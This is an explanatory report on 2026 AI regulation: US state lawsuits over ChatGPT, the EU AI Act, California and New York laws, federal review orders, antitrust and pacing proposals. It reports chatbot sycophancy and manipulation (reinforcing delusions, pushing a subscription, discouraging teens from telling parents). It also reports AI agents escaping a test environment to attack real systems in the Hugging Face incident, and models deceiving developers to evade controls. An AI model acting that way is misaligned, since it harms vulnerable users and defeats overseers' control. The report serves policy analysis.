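In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. These eight states coordinated their cases and share lawyers but sued separately (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). According to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026), suing separately lets each attorney general use their own state's consumer protection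 law. Texas has since sued too, according to Newsroom America's *Texas Lawsuit Against OpenAI Could Serve as Template for AI Litigation* (2026).

The eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it imitate compassion to win users' trust. They say the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety testing while it pursued profit. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents.

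The Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) makes the most detailed claim about money. It alleges in its complaint that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to prolong conversations because longer conversations produce training data and help sell more expensive subscriptions. Its main example is Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. According to Florida, ChatGPT told him that he needed a paid subscription to develop the idea, and he bought one. Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable.

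These are accusations that no court had tested when the states filed their suits. Some of the evidence is weak. Florida cites an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but "yes" is the right answer to many questions.

The public record supports a narrower claim than Florida's. OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and the company withdrew the April update within days, which suggests that it did not intend to make the model flatter users. But it let good user ratings outweigh its own testers' doubts, then went back to another version that flattered people. A court might find this conduct careless or misleading without finding it deliberate.

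OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competing products lack, and that no system can be perfect. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the eight states' suits may predate ChatGPT for Teens, but the states doubt that the newer version is any safer. Common Sense Media has urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it can offer teenagers a safe product.

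The eight U.S. states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and court orders to change ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. A consumer protection case could therefore affect research on models that consumers have never used.

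OpenAI also says it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". This would suit its commercial interests, since a company that has to bear the cost of protecting its users will want its rivals to bear it too. Meta made a similar appeal in August 2026, after agreeing to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram in an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

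The concern extends beyond OpenAI. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to twelve companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that had sexually inappropriate conversations with children. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) says internal Meta documents allowed the company's assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children". The letter was a warning to the industry and does not show that all twelve companies had done this.

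### Advertising or subscriptions

How a company earns money from a chatbot affects how much it gains from keeping people talking. Suppose each hour of conversation costs it 10 cents in computing power. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and talks for an hour a day leaves the company $17 after computing costs. One who talks for six hours a day leaves it only $2. If the company instead earns 15 cents an hour from advertising, the one-hour user leaves it $1.50 a month after computing costs and the six-hour user $9.

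These invented figures suggest that advertising gives a company a stronger reason to prolong conversations. But a company that sells subscriptions still has an incentive to make people attached to its chatbot, because someone who thinks of it as a friend is less likely to cancel. Limits on free use can also turn the most attached users into paying ones. ChatGPT carried no advertising when OpenAI released the flattering update, so a ban on advertising would not have prevented the update.

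Companies could make success depend less on attention by changing how they measure it. A product team could count how many users solved their problem, or ask users a month later whether the chatbot had helped. Such measures are slower and more expensive than counting daily visits. A version that people used less would also sometimes score better, which is difficult for a company trying to show investors that it is growing.

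### Harms below the threshold

Safety frameworks give these users little protection because they mostly address catastrophes. In 2025, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch focused mainly on malicious users. The company also checked answers to questions about suicide and health, but a person whom ChatGPT gradually draws into a delusion may never ask a dangerous question. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers harmful manipulation, so a framework can include some psychological harms. But a threshold based on mass casualties will still exclude a small harm to each of a million people.

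OpenAI's promise to block launches over a model's behaviour partly fills that gap. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is consistent with the promise, since deception was one of the problems it had listed. But OpenAI is not publicly known to have held back a model for being too agreeable, which is when user ratings would give it the strongest reason to launch.

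## What have laws added, and has commercial pressure weakened them?

Only OpenAI can enforce its promise to hold back a model that flatters people, but some of its other safety duties are now law. The European Union and California require the largest AI developers to assess severe risks, explain how they manage them and report serious incidents. New York is due to follow on 1 January 2027. None of these laws requires a company to get permission before releasing a model.

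### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold or of learning that the model will, so the Commission can find out about a model before its training ends.

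Article 55 requires these developers to test their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect their models and equipment against cyberattack. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

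These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice with more detail. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must show that it meets the duties in another adequate way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

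Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. They have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that signatories must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

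Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine companies. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

Lawyers disagree about how far these powers go. Barry Scannell, a member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and can only impose fines. But Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 allows it to fine a developer that fails to comply. Scannell is right that the final sanction is a fine, but the maximum is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a full year, its maximum fine would be about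 $2 billion.

Article 93 also lets the Commission make voluntary promises legally binding if a developer offers, during talks with the AI Office, to reduce a systemic risk. The company could not then drop the commitment by publishing a new version of its safety framework.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

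These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law protects certain employees who report dangers and prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk.

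SB 53 therefore makes a company's own safety rules legally binding, but the company still writes them. It has a reason to promise less, because breaking a promise can now be illegal. Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so the state can't automatically enforce everything in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous but said it had complied. A company that writes its own rules can benefit from ambiguous wording, even if the ambiguity was unintended.

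The law also defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The break-in at Hugging Face is not known to have physically hurt anyone. It might qualify under another part of the definition, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, if that behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk.

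New York's RAISE Act was much weaker by the time it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after negotiating amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the text closer to SB 53. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York kept a shorter deadline than SB 53 for reporting incidents and assigned oversight to a new office in its financial regulator.

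| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^25 calculations, or that the Commission designates | Developers above 10^26 calculations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same as California |
| Main documents | Risk report to the AI Office before release | Public framework, and a public report with each new model | Public framework and reports |
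| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power over releases | Commission can request restriction or recall, backed by fines | None | None |

A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue and would not deter a company from a profitable launch. The state laws therefore rely on publicity, whistleblowers and the embarrassment of a public case.

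### How a 90-day review became a 30-day one

Before 2025, an order from President Biden required developers of powerful models to share their safety test results with the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. His administration began to reconsider after Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Some officials compared the system they had in mind to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before companies can sell them (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

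The draft order of May 2026 was much milder. Developers could choose to give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, then cancelled the event. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and the investor David Sacks had all spoken to Trump between the previous night and that morning, and quotes a source who called the order "just something doomers wanted".

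The industry was divided. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured voluntary vetting. Semafor attributes the objectors' success to allies among White House economic officials and the vice president's staff.

Trump signed a nearly identical order without a ceremony on 2 June, with the review period cut to a maximum of 30 days. The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval. The draft had ruled this out too, so the objectors shortened a review that was already voluntary.

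The lost 60 days could still matter, because a government team with three months could repeat its tests and check whether the developer had fixed the problems it found. But a company only a few months ahead of its rivals might lose most of that lead by waiting 90 days, and would have had good reason to refuse. A 30-day review may therefore be more useful if companies accept it but would avoid a 90-day one.

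The order's scope is a bigger limitation. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that deceived its own developer, would not qualify on those grounds alone.

Critics objected to the order for opposite reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that officials could use such open-ended orders to gain more control over AI. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute called it a step in the right direction but said the agency's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*).

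A voluntary review can also miss the companies that most need it. The consultant Craig McDonogh, whose analysis PPC Land (2026) describes, expects firms that already test thoroughly to take part and gain official approval, while careless ones can decline without consequences.

The timing is good evidence that lobbying delayed the order, and the lobbying probably helped shorten the review. But Trump was easy to persuade. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China, and one of Axios' sources said Trump "just hates regulation".

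### What Europe postponed

In Europe, companies won more time on a different set of rules, the AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a school place or a visa. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed a delay for high-risk systems.

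The delay became law in July 2026. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that rules for uses such as education, biometrics and migration will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in physical products from August 2028. These are delays of 16 and 12 months.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives mostly practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies needed and the national bodies that would check compliance were both late, which made the burden heavier than expected. Penalising companies for not meeting standards that did not exist would have been unreasonable. But regulators could have set a shorter delay tied to the standards' completion, and companies had lobbied for a long one.

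The same law added a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, and kept the duties for the most capable models in force. Commercial pressure therefore weakened the Act's timetable more than its rules for frontier developers.

### The attempt to override state laws

The US companies' other main goal has been to stop states from regulating AI. They argue that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow and that a single state should not set policy for a national industry. These are reasonable arguments for a federal law, but some proposals would have removed state rules without replacing them.

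The Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. In March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that called on Congress to override state laws.

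An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so an override still depends on Congress or the courts. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days of Trump's order. Senators from both parties had also voted almost unanimously against a ban on state AI laws. The federal threat may still have influenced what states were willing to pass, but New York's technology companies and their investors were pressing for changes at the same time, and the two influences are hard to separate.

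### Campaign money on both sides

AI companies and their investors also try to influence who writes the rules. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state-by-state regulation. It raised $125 million that year. Brockman gave his own money rather than OpenAI's. By February 2026, Meta had committed about $65 million to separate funds focused on state elections.

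On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. By then, the funds seeking lighter rules had about $190 million. These early figures do not include everything either side raised or spent before the November elections.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Some of the ads against him were about his earlier work for the data company Palantir, not AI. Such ads make it harder to tell whether voters care about AI regulation, but the campaign still shows other legislators that proposing it can make them a target.

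### Who benefits from lighter or stricter rules?

The best argument for lighter rules is that compliance has fixed costs. If reports, lawyers and tests cost $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but only 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. Strict rules could protect the largest companies from new competitors. Rules can also become outdated quickly in a field that changes every few months, and a country that slows its own developers may fall behind one that doesn't.

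SB 53 largely addresses the concern about small firms by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties. The EU's threshold depends on computing power alone, so it could affect a smaller company that trained one very large model. Such a company could also face a fine well above 3% of its turnover, because the limit is 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The argument about national advantage is harder to dismiss, but acting on it can limit what other governments learn about a danger. When the Commission sought access to Mythos, Anthropic told it that US permission was needed, according to CNBC's sources, cited by PPC Land. They said Washington was reluctant to share the model with foreign governments because it wanted to keep its lead. The Commission announced an agreement on 1 June, after weeks of talks.

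Advocates of stricter rules answer that other dangerous industries have compulsory checks. Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*, quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who compares AI with aviation, medicines and nuclear power and calls for a pre-release review "with real teeth". Those industries still innovate, but new medicines and reactors take years to approve, and AI companies fear that kind of delay.

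Both sides accuse their opponents of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. The usual charge is that companies use money and access to weaken rules. The RAISE Act and the June order support this charge, since both became weaker after companies objected.

Sacks made the opposite charge in October 2025, when he was Trump's AI adviser, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which exempts start-ups. That is a good answer about start-ups but not about larger rivals. Anthropic already published a safety framework and risk assessments, so SB 53 required less new work from it than from a competitor that published neither.

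A company's support for a rule is more convincing when the rule could stop its own products. In 2024, California's legislature passed such a bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one that would have prevented the state from suing before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

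Anthropic has therefore supported more regulation than most of its rivals, but it also helped weaken the bill that would have restricted it most. This record fits neither Sacks's accusation nor the view that the company wants strict rules regardless of their drawbacks.

### The first investigations

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could investigate AI companies without a new AI law because it can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

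The FTC's power to punish deception could give voluntary promises some legal force. If a company tells customers that it monitors its models and doesn't, the FTC may have a case. But a company that promised nothing would be harder to accuse, so this power has the same weakness as SB 53.

The European Commission began talking to OpenAI and Anthropic in July about their agents' break-ins. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests covered the security of test environments, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

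Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission now plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' most promising defence is that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. However, the clause, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, does not exempt testing "in real world conditions". The agents attacked real systems, but their developers had meant to keep them in a closed environment. The Act defines real-world testing as something a developer does to gather data outside a laboratory or simulation, which does not easily cover an accident.

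The Commission told MLex that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Act updated if the exemption turns out to cover escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the exemption doesn't cover them, because the law cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that has left its controlled environment.

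The Act's wording supports both sides. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that arise from a model's development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. The companies' position is probably strongest for models they had never released. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident, if OpenAI was selling that model in Europe at the time.

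If the exemption does apply, SB 53 would still require OpenAI to send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal models, but OpenAI might not have to report an escaped agent that damaged computers without injuring anyone.

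## What could bind rival companies to the same rules?

The laws now in force make the largest AI developers report dangers, but none limits how fast a company may build more powerful models. A company that slows down alone therefore loses ground to its rivals. A rule that slowed all the companies together would remove this disadvantage. It could come from a legislature, the companies themselves, their insurers or a treaty.

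### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, which AI company employees signed in July 2026, said that society "may need the option to buy time" and that the world lacked the tools to do it. It did not call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, so its position had support near the top of four rival companies.

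John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter because he thought it would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Such common knowledge could be valuable in itself. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms race or slow down depending only on what each expects the other to do.

The letter's weakest point is that it doesn't specify a speed, a way to measure it or who would enforce it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody designs a better one first.

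### Amodei's five principles

Amodei has gone further than the letter. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Outside testers would check each model for four dangers, and the government could block its release. By November he wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use too. The Hugging Face break-in had happened between the two proposals, during an internal test that the power to block releases would not have covered.

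Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the November proposal:

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and discloses serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | A government agency, or a private tester that it licenses, tests frontier models, and the government can block those that pose an unacceptable risk |
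| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | A company waits before using a much more capable model to improve later ones |
| Pacing | The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry |

The speed limit is the most specific proposal. Amodei wants to prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement, but companies have used AI for years to write routine code and make their chips more efficient. The law would impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, rather than define which of these tasks are dangerous.

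The wait would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by making a series of small improvements. If the law set the threshold at 10% better on some test, a company could make five successive improvements of 9% each and end up with a model 54% better without waiting, unless the law compared each model with the last one subject to the wait. Lifland estimated the effect of a 60-to-90-day wait by assuming that it covered every small improvement, and called that assumption generous.

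The fifth principle is the vaguest. Amodei has more confidence in blocking models that reach a capability threshold "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" than in limiting the computing power companies spend on research. Lifland has the opposite preference.

Amodei says he wants a law because one careless company could endanger everyone, even if all the others were careful. It is uncertain whether such a law will be enacted. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may cooperate because they have seen the consequences of inaction.

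### What an inspector would measure

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which the group wrote within about a week of the employees' letter, sets out four possible rules:

| Rule | What auditors would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause | That all computing power goes to serving customers | Companies could prepare data for training later |
| Fixed shares, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | What each company's chips are doing | It gains most of its time early, before models are at their most dangerous |
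| An age limit, so that only models at least nine months old can help with AI research | How staff use models inside the company | Auditors must recognise AI research when they see it |
| A limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | Independent assessors' estimates | The estimates are subjective, and companies will put pressure on the assessors |

Regulators would struggle to directly enforce a minimum share for safety research, because much research improves both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this share to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost and give its rivals the benefit. But companies might keep their best methods out of the published work, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models.

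The age limit could win support from people who doubt that AI will improve itself very quickly. It would delay progress most if that happened, so they would expect to lose little by accepting it.

The 1% monthly risk limit is much looser than it looks. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 42%. The AI Futures Project itself calls the limit "enormously high" and compares it with the FAA's limit for aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk, spread evenly over the month, is nearly 14,000 times as high per hour, and the accident would be far worse than a plane crash.

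In July the group still considered a risk limit the ideal system if governments had time to prepare it, but by November its doubts had grown. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would make unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to approve, and companies could carry on as before with official approval. Amodei's plan has the same problem because it relies on someone judging when a risk is unacceptable.

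The group now prefers to limit how companies use their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log every job its chips run, that an independent auditor check the log, and that a rule cap the share of chips used to make models more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from about two-thirds to a fifth, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Companies could therefore earn money from most of the chips they took off research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by a year.

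Cheating is the main difficulty. According to the longer web version of the plan, basic auditing would not stop companies from evading it, but extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company under a 15% cap could actually be spending 21%. Other rules depend on the same records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could evade almost any limit on research, including a waiting period, by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

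Some of the burden could also fall on customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that can move only a limited amount of computing power away from customers and cannot delay any capability past a deadline. In the model, moving this computing power to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Cutting capability research as well lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point, even under the best such rule tested. This suggests that a government unwilling to accept long delays could still gain a lot from compulsory safety research, though customers would get worse service.

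California may test some of these ideas before Congress does. A bill introduced there on 8 December would cap computing power for frontier research and impose a waiting period, both from April 2027, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The bill would cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on such research and have trained at least one model above the EU's computing threshold. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

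### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Companies could act faster than legislators by signing a contract with one another, but US competition law may forbid it. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But if rivals agree to fix prices or restrict output, courts normally rule the agreement illegal without considering its purpose.

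Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies competition law to four ways of pausing development after a model fails a safety test. A company that pauses on its own runs little legal risk because it has made no agreement with its rivals. If several companies contract to pause together, a court could treat the contract as an illegal restriction on output. It is easier to defend, but still risky, for each company to promise a shared auditor that it will pause when any company's model fails. If a law orders all the companies to pause, they do not violate competition law by obeying.

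Coordination between rivals carries a real legal risk. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports a September lawsuit alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. By then, the leaders of several rivals had publicly endorsed Amodei's first essay on pacing. Publicly agreeing with an essay is much weaker evidence of a conspiracy than a contract would be, but a company's lawyers might still advise the company to say less.

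AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" means building barriers that protect a company from competitors. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrower exemption in the annual defence bill.

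People on different political sides are suspicious of the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that want both safety regulation and permission to agree on limits. The two requests are compatible, since companies could use an antitrust exemption until a law passed. But a joint slowdown would also let today's leaders spend less on research while still selling their existing models, so Ferguson has reason to be wary.

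Most of the competition experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies, such as prompt answers about whether a particular plan was legal. One expert warned in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the agencies could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition. If that is right, guidance might protect joint testing but not a joint pause.

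Companies can already do some safety work together. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, helps its members share information. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for such work than the debate over an antitrust exemption suggests.

Even with an exemption, companies would still have to keep their word. In the two-lab example, a lab gains 20.7 by being hasty, so a contract would need a penalty above 20.7, or above 41.4 if the lab had only a 50% chance of being caught. An exemption could help by making such a contract enforceable in court, but without penalties and inspectors, the exemption would only legalize a promise that each company had reason to break.

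### Making careless companies pay

Liability could change a lab's choice without anyone setting a speed. In the two-lab example, care becomes the better choice once a disaster would cost the lab more than about 514. The lab already stands to lose 100, so its liability to other people would have to add about 414, which is only about 4% of the 10,000 in harm that a disaster does to outsiders.

But victims may struggle to prove their case. If they won only one time in ten, each win would have to cost the lab 4,140. The lab must also have the money. If it had only 200 left after a disaster, it would be what lawyers call judgment-proof, unable to pay enough to change its choice even if victims always won.

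Compulsory insurance would make the lab pay in advance. Suppose a careful lab has a 0.5% chance of causing the disaster and a hasty lab has a 5.5% chance. A fair premium for 414 of cover would be about 2 for the careful lab and 23 for the hasty one. The difference is 20.7, exactly what a lab gains from haste, so requiring slightly more cover would make it better for a lab to be careful. If the insurer could not tell the two labs apart and charged them the same premium, both would still choose to be hasty.

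Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company that will not pay for the damage has less reason to prevent it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect. Insurers can inspect a company, charge it more for taking risks, refuse to cover it or pay for safety research. But they have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information.

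Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people outside the market, since customers already give companies some reason to avoid faults in their products. He proposes compulsory cover for catastrophic risks, ideally from a single specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. A sole insurer would not face the competition that led New York's garages to lower their standards for exhaust tests. Joint owners would also share the cost of one another's disasters, so each would have a reason to insist that its rivals take care. Trout would not let a company meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone. He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

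Insurance is weakest against the worst outcomes. Insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and no payment could compensate for human extinction. Policies also cap payouts, and harm beyond the cap costs neither the company nor its insurer anything more.

Amodei wants companies to face liability as well as regulation. He would hold a company liable when it fails to take reasonable care, even if it has obeyed every AI law. Mowshowitz agrees, and considers liability vital but insufficient on its own.

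### Agreements between countries

A US law could bind American companies, but not their Chinese competitors. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios reports in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

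The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Even a written promise would be hard to check, because an inspector cannot tell from outside whether an officer made a decision or merely approved one made by a machine.

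Britain wants a broader agreement. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists subjects for negotiation but does not yet propose a limit on development. The Compact could bring in many countries with little difficulty, but principles loose enough for all of them to accept may not slow anyone's AI development.

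An international agreement to slow down would need much stronger verification than a domestic law. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors would be enough for American companies, perhaps with software that proves what a chip has been doing. A company could defeat such software only by physically tampering with its own data centres. A government could do that too, and it could also interfere with the supply of chips or build undeclared data centres. Inspectors would therefore need tools such as devices that monitor traffic between chips, or modified chips that can run models but not train them. If countries agreed to slow down before these tools were ready, they might have to shut down most of their AI chips.

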